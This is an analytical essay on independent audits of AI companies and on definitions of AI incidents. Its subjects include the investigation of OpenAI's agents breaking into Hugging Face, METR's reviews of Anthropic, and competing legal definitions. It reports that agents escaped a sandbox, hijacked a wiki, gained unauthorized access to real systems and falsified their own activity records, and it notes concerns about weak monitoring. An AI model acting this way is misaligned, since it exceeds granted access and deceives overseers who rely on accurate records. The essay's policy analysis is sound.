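| Thirty verbatim excerpts | Text that reveals how OpenAI trains its models | Passages more alarming than the paraphrases |
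| Removal of some figures | The scale of OpenAI's computing | Very little |
| Fixed dates | Details of earlier training | Earlier incidents |
| No examination of OpenAI's response | Weak points in its defenses | Warnings that staff missed |
| No use of the main model involved | Abilities of an unreleased model | How readily it would misbehave again |

OpenAI removed some numbers about the scale of the transcripts and part of one agent's name. Neither omission makes the company look better, and the missing numbers are the easiest to accept.

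The cap on excerpts is harder to judge because, without the omitted passages, outsiders cannot tell how many contained a secret. Companies guard their models' raw reasoning because competitors can train on it, but the distillers Anthropic accused had collected millions of exchanges, so seventy more short excerpts would hardly have helped them. A few lines might still reveal something about OpenAI's training methods, but OpenAI could have removed those lines and left the rest. It may have chosen a fixed number because it had no time to check each excerpt.

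Secrecy explains the limits on scope less well. OpenAI could already redact anything non-public, so it didn't need to rule out questions to keep the answers from being published. It may have worried about what the investigators would remember. It was also still conducting its own investigation, and its staff were unusually busy. But it excluded the subjects most likely to embarrass it, such as how its defenses failed and how it responded.

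OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and restricted it from research access, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That makes the refusal look less like special treatment of outsiders, though it still prevented them from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances.

Some bad news remained in the report after redaction. Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to tamper with the records of their own actions, and had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The investigators also stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for that, but the statement is more useful than an unexplained redaction.

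OpenAI covered some of the excluded subjects in its own report, published the same day. It admitted that it had not known about the breach for about a week and that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

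Hugging Face had published its own account four weeks earlier, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. It was describing an attack on its own computers, so its evidence did not have to come through OpenAI.

### The next invitation

A company can influence a report without removing anything from it. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone, among other things, after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions and describe the company as very forthcoming.

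Refusing a fee therefore did not free METR from pressure, because it depends on AI companies for its next invitation, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for their next contract. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's computers, credits and permission for access depends on it operationally to some extent, even if its staff are honest.

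Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI showed outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while it was still investigating, and gave them more data when they complained of gaps. But if other companies copy the terms, each can choose the questions, the dates and the number of quotations, and then call the result independent. A company that dislikes the result can also invite no one next time.

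Critics of these terms want access that does not depend on goodwill. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their owners also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a good answer to companies that call access impossible, but it is less helpful on publication because much of what nuclear inspectors read remains restricted. SE Gyges focuses instead on personal ties between auditors and companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and METR works in a shared research center that also hosts staff from AI companies.

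OpenAI has since cited the investigation in its replies to Congress. Representative Greg Casar had asked the company for logs of several incidents. In a second letter, Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released them and had referred him to published material, including the work by METR and Redwood. The logs may contain real secrets, but the investigation is a poor substitute for them because it was limited to seven questions and the logs might answer others.

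Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has argued for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that outside scientists should be able to form their own view instead of relying on an evaluator's judgment, and that published evidence makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Companies themselves might accept her further argument that competitors mainly learn about safety methods from one another's publications, because social and legal barriers make it hard to share them in private.

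Cotra thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. That seems optimistic, because she had seen the unredacted transcripts and spoken to OpenAI's staff, while readers got thirty excerpts and a description of the methods, without the prompts or code used in the analysis. Her claim is more convincing about the seven questions than about whether they were the right ones to ask.

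### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic had even more formal power over METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, 2026. According to the review, the company could redact any part of it or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusions.

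Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

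Anthropic's choice not to block criticism is evidence that a company with a veto may still allow it. It doesn't show how often companies do so, because the public may never learn about a vetoed review. Similarly, some New York employers paid for bias audits and never posted them.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and did not inspect the company's systems. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions therefore made the company look better, whatever its reason for them.

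Anthropic may have had a good security reason for removing the examples. An example of failed monitoring might show an attacker, or a misbehaving model, how to avoid detection. It is also embarrassing for a company that says its risks are low. Readers who have seen neither the examples nor Anthropic's reasons for removing them can't tell which consideration mattered more, but they do know that the full evidence was worse, because the reviewers were able to tell them.

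Later terms gave METR the right to make such statements. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

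An auditor's right to say that a conclusion rests on withheld evidence is worth having even when the evidence stays secret. Suppose an auditor concludes that a résumé screener is fair, and the vendor removes two pages from the report. If the auditor may say that the conclusion rests mainly on those pages, an employer knows to be careful. Otherwise, the employer may not realize that the main evidence is missing.

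METR had published criticism of Anthropic before. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a report on sabotage by its models, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discussed the redactions in the public version. An outsider can thus check a company's redactions without publishing the redacted text.

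When several companies take part, an auditor has to negotiate with all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence for publication. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from omissions the report explicitly noted.

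### Events nobody asked the auditors about

A statement about redactions covers only what the auditors saw. In September 2026, reports emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), researchers who looked into the case suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June. If they are right, the company probably knew before the period it let METR and Redwood examine. The investigators could truthfully say that OpenAI had removed nothing else important from their report, while the public did not yet know about a similar case.

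After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of other such cases. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. Whether or not the law required OpenAI to report the German case, a broader agreement with its auditors might have made the case public sooner.

Blumenthal's letter also asked what role OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, had in overseeing the work with independent auditors. Managers whose decisions are being examined have a personal interest in keeping the audit's terms narrow, so in American listed companies a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the financial auditor. An AI company could give such a committee the final say over scope and redactions, though its directors would still have a duty to protect the company's interests.

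Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover faults. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its earlier search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It might not have found this incident otherwise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

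The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. A complete log would let an auditor see which events the company had left out of the questions agreed for the audit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also rely on employees who can explain what the records mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

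OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company cited a breach of trust but gave no details of what they had done.

The three disputed this in a letter published on October 8. Korbak said OpenAI had told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material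 before sharing it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that all three denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The reason Wang reports fits OpenAI's account, because it has no obvious connection with METR. Korbak's version suggests that contact with an auditor mattered, but it rests on a conversation that outsiders can't check. He could also have shared something he wasn't supposed to while doing his job, particularly if the rules were unclear.

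An engineer who believes that a colleague lost his job for talking to METR will probably be more careful about answering an auditor's questions, even if no one has confirmed it. If the auditor never hears about a problem, the company has nothing to redact and can truthfully say it removed nothing important.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". They urged it to keep its promise to place third-party safety monitors inside the company. To be useful, the monitors would need a contract that specifies what employees may tell them without permission and who decides whether someone has broken those rules. Otherwise the company could formally grant generous access while its staff remained afraid to explain what the monitors were looking at.

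### Redaction under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act takes several of these decisions away from the company. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, so the company can't limit the audit to questions it chooses. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and must not try to influence the result.

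The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is positive with comments or negative, the report must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a response that describes what it has done or explains why it has not followed a recommendation.

Article 42 requires the platform to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may first remove confidential information and anything that could create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. But it must send the complete report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and explain the removals. The first reports came out in late 2024.

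A similar rule would have helped with the thirty excerpts. A regulator would have had all of the more than 100 excerpts in the private report and OpenAI's reasons for omitting most of them, and could have checked whether the omitted ones revealed anything about how the company trains its models. It could have done the same with the examples missing from Anthropic's risk report. The public would still have had to trust the regulator's judgment, but the regulator doesn't need the company's invitation to see the next report.

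The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The Act limits this conflict by forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result, barring the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audit for a year before and after it, and requiring a change of auditor after ten years.

Yearly audits are also slow for a case like the attack on Hugging Face. They check whether a company has met its duties over a period, and the public may wait three more months for the report. METR and Redwood published their report on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. A law for AI incidents could require a quick investigation like theirs and let an outside body set its scope and review the redactions.

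## What counts as an AI incident

A law that orders an investigation after every AI incident has to define which events are incidents. The definition also matters to routine audits, because a company tends to keep its best records of the events it has to report, and it affects what the auditor can ask for. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires audits from 2028, the auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. If an event fits no definition in the act, the company could argue that the auditor doesn't need the logs of that event.

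Two companies' incident totals are comparable only if both define an incident the same way. Suppose two chatbot developers each had two cases last year in which a user was harmed and six in which someone noticed the danger in time. The first developer counts only cases of harm and reports two incidents, while the second also counts near misses and reports eight. A newspaper might call the second developer's chatbot four times as dangerous, although the two have the same record.

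### The main definitions

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that drafts policy standards, calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) ranks these events by severity, from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

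The OECD's terms bind nobody, but several laws have their own. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models uses much the same list of harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, it covers four situations:

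- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in doing so shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

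A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

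New York and Illinois copied California's definition. New York had first planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares the main frameworks. The paper also gives the rule used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case.

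| Term | Decisive words | Can it apply without actual harm? | Who must report, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | No | Nobody |
| OECD serious incident | Death or other serious harm | No | Nobody |
| OECD hazard | "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" | Yes | Nobody |
| OECD disaster | Disruption that a society may be unable to cope with | No | Nobody |
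| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death, or "serious harm to a person's health", among others | No | Providers of high-risk systems, in 2 to 15 days |
| EU code of practice, serious incident | The Act's harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Only for some breaches | Companies that signed, in 2 to 15 days |
| California, critical safety incident | Death, injury, mass harm, or "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Only if a model deceives its developer | Frontier developers, in 15 days |
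| New York and Illinois, critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Frontier developers, in 72 hours |
| AI Incident Database | "an alleged harm or near harm event" | Yes | Nobody |

### Where the definitions part

People who study safety often count a near miss as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) and the AI Incident Database both do, but the OECD would call the same event a hazard. If a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, that could be a critical safety incident in California but only a hazard to the OECD. Adding up "incidents" from these sources therefore mixes different kinds of events.

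Under California's SB 53, most events must cause actual harm to count as incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments had narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft as an incident unless someone died or was hurt. This is odd, because companies give the theft of weights as a main reason to keep auditors out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed.

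The laws also differ on which harms they cover. Suppose a résumé screener unlawfully rejects women. The OECD would count this as an incident, because its list includes breaches of labor and human rights. In the EU it could be a serious incident, since the AI Act covers infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a bias audit could uncover an incident that the vendor must report within 15 days. None of the three American states would require a report, because the screener is not a frontier model and discrimination is not on their list. Wei and Heim describe China's 2023 rule, by contrast, as requiring providers of generative AI to report any "illegal content" to the government.

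Definitions also differ on psychological harm. The OECD's framework lists it as a type of harm, while two of California's four categories require death or "bodily injury". If a chatbot worsened a user's depression, the case would not meet that requirement unless the user was physically hurt.

In principle, all these definitions can cover events during testing. The OECD's includes an AI system's "development", and California's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, so it is more likely to apply to a hiring tool than to an unreleased model in a laboratory.

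The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that isn't sure whether an event qualifies might wait until it is sure. Illinois leaves less room for delay, because its 72 hours run from when the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar rule. All three states require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines depend on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. The code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

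### Two cases under each definition

The first case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the second, hypothetical case, a user asks a popular chatbot how much of a painkiller to take, and it recommends a dangerous dose. The user takes it and spends a week in the hospital. The last column of the table shows what changes if a pharmacist notices the mistake before the user takes the dose.

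| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | Bad advice, user in the hospital | Bad advice, pharmacist notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident, if a breach of computer systems is harm to property | Incident, probably a serious one | Hazard |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful: nobody died, and serious harm to property or rights is unproven | Serious incident | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Serious incident | Not covered |
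| California, New York and Illinois | Doubtful: depends on the clause about deception | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Incident Database | Included | Included | Included as a near harm |

The three states' laws would not cover the painkiller case even if the user died. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, but nobody had lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The states wrote these laws for disasters and left everyday harm to other rules, such as product liability. A company could therefore truthfully report no critical safety incidents even if its chatbot often hurt people.

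The AI Act's definition fits the painkiller case, but a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 73 might not require anyone to report it. The code of practice fills that gap for developers that have signed it, including OpenAI.

### Did California's law cover the break-in?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, testified at a hearing on August 10, 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Goyal and colleagues also write that it did not trigger mandatory reporting. Under the statute, that conclusion is less certain than these statements suggest.

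There were no known deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. A developer must report under that clause only if all its conditions are met.

One condition is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena examined the case in July, they found it arguable whether it met this condition, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Sixteen days after Snow's testimony, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, which is much stronger evidence of deception than outsiders had in July.

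Another condition is that the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also think the event arguably meets this condition. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the public broadcaster KQED, states that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion's wording is narrower than that.

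The hardest condition, in their view, is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and most improvements in a model's abilities make its possible mistakes more serious. But the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents had done both. A developer would still have to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the statute gives no method for measuring that.

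The officials' answer is defensible, but not because safety tests are exempt. The case for reporting also became stronger after they gave it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law is circular. A developer may have to investigate to find out whether a model behaved deceptively or showed increased risk, yet incident reports are meant to produce that kind of information.

A required report would have added little in this case. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on July 20, so a report would have been due by August 4. It would have given the date of the event, the reasons it qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI had already made much of this public, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law. A reporting requirement matters more when a company stays silent, as OpenAI did about the German website its agents hijacked in May, but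 Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that case either.

The New York and Illinois laws could not have applied, since both take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in New York's financial regulator will be able to make rules, which might let it clarify the definition. California has less flexibility. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve, but the statute's yearly review of definitions covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and not "critical safety incident".

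OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It proposed covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording would clearly have covered the break-in and would include near misses. It would not cover a model that escaped its test environment but attacked only OpenAI's own systems, so it may not cover the next accident.

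### Whether disagreement over terms prevents audits

Auditors don't all have to use the same criterion for an incident, so the lack of agreed terms is a poor argument against auditing companies, though it is a good argument against ranking them by their incident totals.

METR and Redwood investigated the break-in without deciding whether it was a critical safety incident, because they had other questions to answer. Anthropic could search its transcripts for unauthorized access to real systems because that description was clear enough. New York City's hiring audits don't need a definition of an incident.

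Auditors can also work with several definitions at once if the company has recorded the facts. A useful log would show what the system did, whom it harmed and how badly, whether it was in a test or in public use, and how the company found out. From such logs, an auditor could tell that both chatbot developers in the earlier example had two cases of harm and six near misses, however each defines an incident.

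An auditor can reclassify an event only if the company recorded it. If the company records only what it must report, the auditor has no record of other events to review. A law can therefore require companies to log many events, including near misses, while requiring a short report on only a few grave ones.

The Illinois law doesn't require the auditor to check whether a company told the state about each critical safety incident. The yearly audit covers the section on safety frameworks and public reports, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. The auditor will check whether the company follows its own procedures for "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".

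Even a shared definition would not make companies' incident totals comparable. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that makes it hard for customers to complain could therefore report fewer incidents than a safer rival. Totals also don't account for the number of users, and eight incidents among 10 million users is ten times the rate of eight among 100 million.

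Companies would also have to agree on what counts as one incident. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions during the break-in, but most people would call the break-in one incident. The count is less obvious if a chatbot gives the same dangerous dose to 1,000 people over six months. One company might record a single fault, while another might record 1,000 harmed users. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems.

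California will report yearly on critical safety incidents from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but only with anonymized and aggregated figures. The public won't be able to use these reports to compare companies, so companies' fear of unfair rankings is a weak objection to them. For the same reason, they won't show the public which developer has improved.

### Efforts to agree on terms

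Three American states have quickly converged on similar frontier AI laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". A developer can use one definition of a critical safety incident in all three states, though the reporting deadlines differ. The shared definition makes reports easier to compare, but it is narrow and may have missed the best-known AI incident of 2026.

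The OECD has concentrated on the form of the report. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four systems, and added 19 that supplied missing information. The resulting form has 29 items, of which seven are compulsory:

- a title;
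- a description;
- how the AI system was related to the event;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the system and the company that developed it are all optional in the OECD's form. This makes it easier for the public to report incidents, but a valid report could be useless for comparing companies or finding duplicates. The OECD allows authorities to make more items compulsory, and a regulator that receives reports from developers should do so. California requires the date but doesn't separately ask for the severity or the type of harm, so even a complete Californian report would leave gaps in the OECD's form.

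Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template and monitoring guidelines, and identify further differences that a common form would have to resolve. For example, the European Commission's template includes a question about when an incident ended but doesn't specify whether that means when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped. Its questions are also mainly about harm to users, while the OECD's form covers a wider range of people. The victim in the painkiller case was a user, but a rejected job applicant usually isn't, because it is the employer who uses the screening tool.

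They think definitions need reconciling more than categories do. A database can usefully sort the same event in several ways, but a definition determines who has a legal duty, so conflicting definitions cause trouble for companies.

A single agreed definition may still be the wrong goal. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They found that reporting systems rarely both promote learning from mistakes and hold companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reports, as it did among pilots. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers, alongside its other oversight. A broad definition that includes near misses is useful for learning but too wide for penalties. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose light reports on many kinds of AI event, with heavier duties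 for a few.

The terms could differ in scope and still be compatible if everyone recorded the same basic facts and could place an event on the same scale. A regulator would then know that a Californian critical safety incident that caused no harm is a hazard in the OECD's terms.

### How to tell whether it has worked

A good way to test whether companies, regulators and public databases share a definition of an AI incident would be to give their staff the same 100 descriptions of real events and ask each group separately which were incidents. Governments adopting the same form would be weak evidence of a shared definition, because people can fill in the same form differently.

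Suppose a company and a regulator each call 80 of the 100 events incidents, and they agree on 84 events overall. That sounds good, but they would agree on about 68 by chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Their agreement is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect. If agreement rose after they adopted common terms, the terms would be helping. The test should include many borderline cases, because everyone will agree that a fatal accident is an incident.

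Regulators would also need to know how many incidents are never reported to them. In aviation, Wei and Heim cite a study that found that pilots, airports and others reported about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other sources supplemented the main reporting system.

AI regulators could roughly estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two independent lists. If a developer's log contains 60 incidents, a public complaints line has 40, and 20 appear on both, the developer logged half of the incidents that the public reported. The log therefore probably contains about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 120. The true number could be higher, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Comparing the number of incidents logged by two companies would be useful only if such estimates showed that both were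 logging a similar share of their incidents.

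## Describing the causes of incidents and their remedies

Companies and regulators could agree on which events are incidents and still disagree about why they happened. Knowing what caused an incident is more useful to other developers than a count of incidents, because the cause suggests what they should change. Publishing the cause is also riskier for the company, since it may indicate who was at fault.

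### Trigger, contributing factor and root cause

Suppose an investigator looks into the chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The day before, the developer had released a new version that confused two products of different strengths. The release was the **trigger**, the event that set off the incident. A filter that normally stops the chatbot from recommending doses wasn't running in the phone app. The missing filter was a **contributing factor**, a condition that made the harm more likely but wasn't enough to cause it. The developer also didn't require staff to repeat the medical tests before each release. The investigator would probably call this the **root cause**, the underlying condition whose removal would have prevented the incident.

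| Cause named | Who looks responsible | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The new version | The engineer who released it | Restore the old version |
| The missing filter | The team behind the phone app | Turn on the filter |
| No rule on testing | The managers | Require medical tests before every release |

Restoring the old version would correct this mistake, but the next release might contain another. A testing rule would also catch errors about other drugs, though it would delay every release. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to stop investigating once it finds the trigger.

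The choice also affects lawsuits. Employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes, so the injured user could sue the company over the engineer's mistake alone. But if the company writes in its own report that managers had allowed untested releases for two years, everyone harmed in that period could cite the report in their own lawsuits.

More than one condition can meet the definition of a root cause. Without the new version, this incident wouldn't have happened either. An investigator could also look further back and find that managers had skipped the testing rule because a competitor was about to launch a similar product. Where to stop is partly a matter of judgment, so two competent investigators may stop at different points.

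McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the companies best able to explain AI failures are the most reluctant to put those explanations in writing, because plaintiffs could obtain them in discovery. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, points to a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, and to about 2,000 similar lawsuits still pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them harms or incidents.

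McGregor suggests that a company's lawyers turn each incident into a new engineering requirement, worded so that it doesn't add to the company's liability. In the painkiller case, the file might then include an instruction to run medical tests before every release, but not the reason for it. The chatbot would be safer, but an auditor reading the file a year later couldn't tell what had gone wrong or whether the remedy addressed the cause.

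In aviation, American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use facts its investigators collected. The board can therefore publish a probable cause without deciding who should pay.

### What the existing schemes record

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents in that database and two schemes that researchers use to classify them. The scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mainly covers harm, and the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme covers technical causes.

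MITRE ATLAS, a catalog kept by the nonprofit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aim and method and links them to possible defenses. There are also proposed forms for reporting flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes one for outsiders who find a problem in a general-purpose model.

| Scheme | What it records | The painkiller case |
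|---|---|---|
| CSET | Type of harm, whether it happened or nearly did, the people, place and system involved | Physical harm to a user |
| GMF | The system's goal, its method and the technical cause of failure, each marked as known or potential | A language model answering questions, which potentially failed because of the update |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's aims and methods, and defenses against them | Nothing, because nobody attacked the chatbot |
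| Flaw report form | The system's version, the circumstances, and a description that helps the developer reproduce the problem | The question, the wrong answer and the version that gave it |

These schemes reasonably record different things because they have different purposes. But none has an obvious place for the cause that mattered most, the managers' failure to require tests. Someone who combined all four records would know who was hurt, what the chatbot did and perhaps which technical change was responsible, but not how to prevent the next incident.

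The schemes also fit some other kinds of event poorly. GMF isn't suited to a deepfake, where the software worked as designed and a person misused it. ATLAS fits the break-in at Hugging Face awkwardly, because AI agents were the attackers rather than the target. Sidhu and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across the wider set of frameworks, and they argue that these make later analysis shallower and less accurate.

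Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System covers management as well as pilots. Its four levels are the pilot's own act, the conditions in the cockpit, the quality of supervision, and the decisions of the organization. An equivalent for AI could use the supervision and organization levels almost unchanged.

### When nobody knows the cause

By 2024, researchers had applied the CSET scheme to 214 of the database's incidents and GMF to 188, so only about a quarter of the incidents had an entry for technical causes. Many of those entries were educated guesses based on news reports.

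Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. An unavailable fact exists, but the person classifying the incident can't see it. For example, several car crash reports may name the same driver-assistance system without giving technical details, so an editor can't tell whether one fault caused all the crashes or each had its own.

Some facts about an incident are unattainable, even for the company. The company may never have kept a log, or someone may have destroyed it. A customer may have altered the system in ways the developer never saw. Sometimes the missing fact is what would have happened without the AI. If a résumé screener gives a woman a low score and a recruiter then rejects her, nobody can be sure that the recruiter would have hired her without the score.

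Some incidents also have no clear beginning. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, but it is unclear when the faulty parts entered the process. If a system changed several times while it was doing harm, each version may have failed for a different reason.

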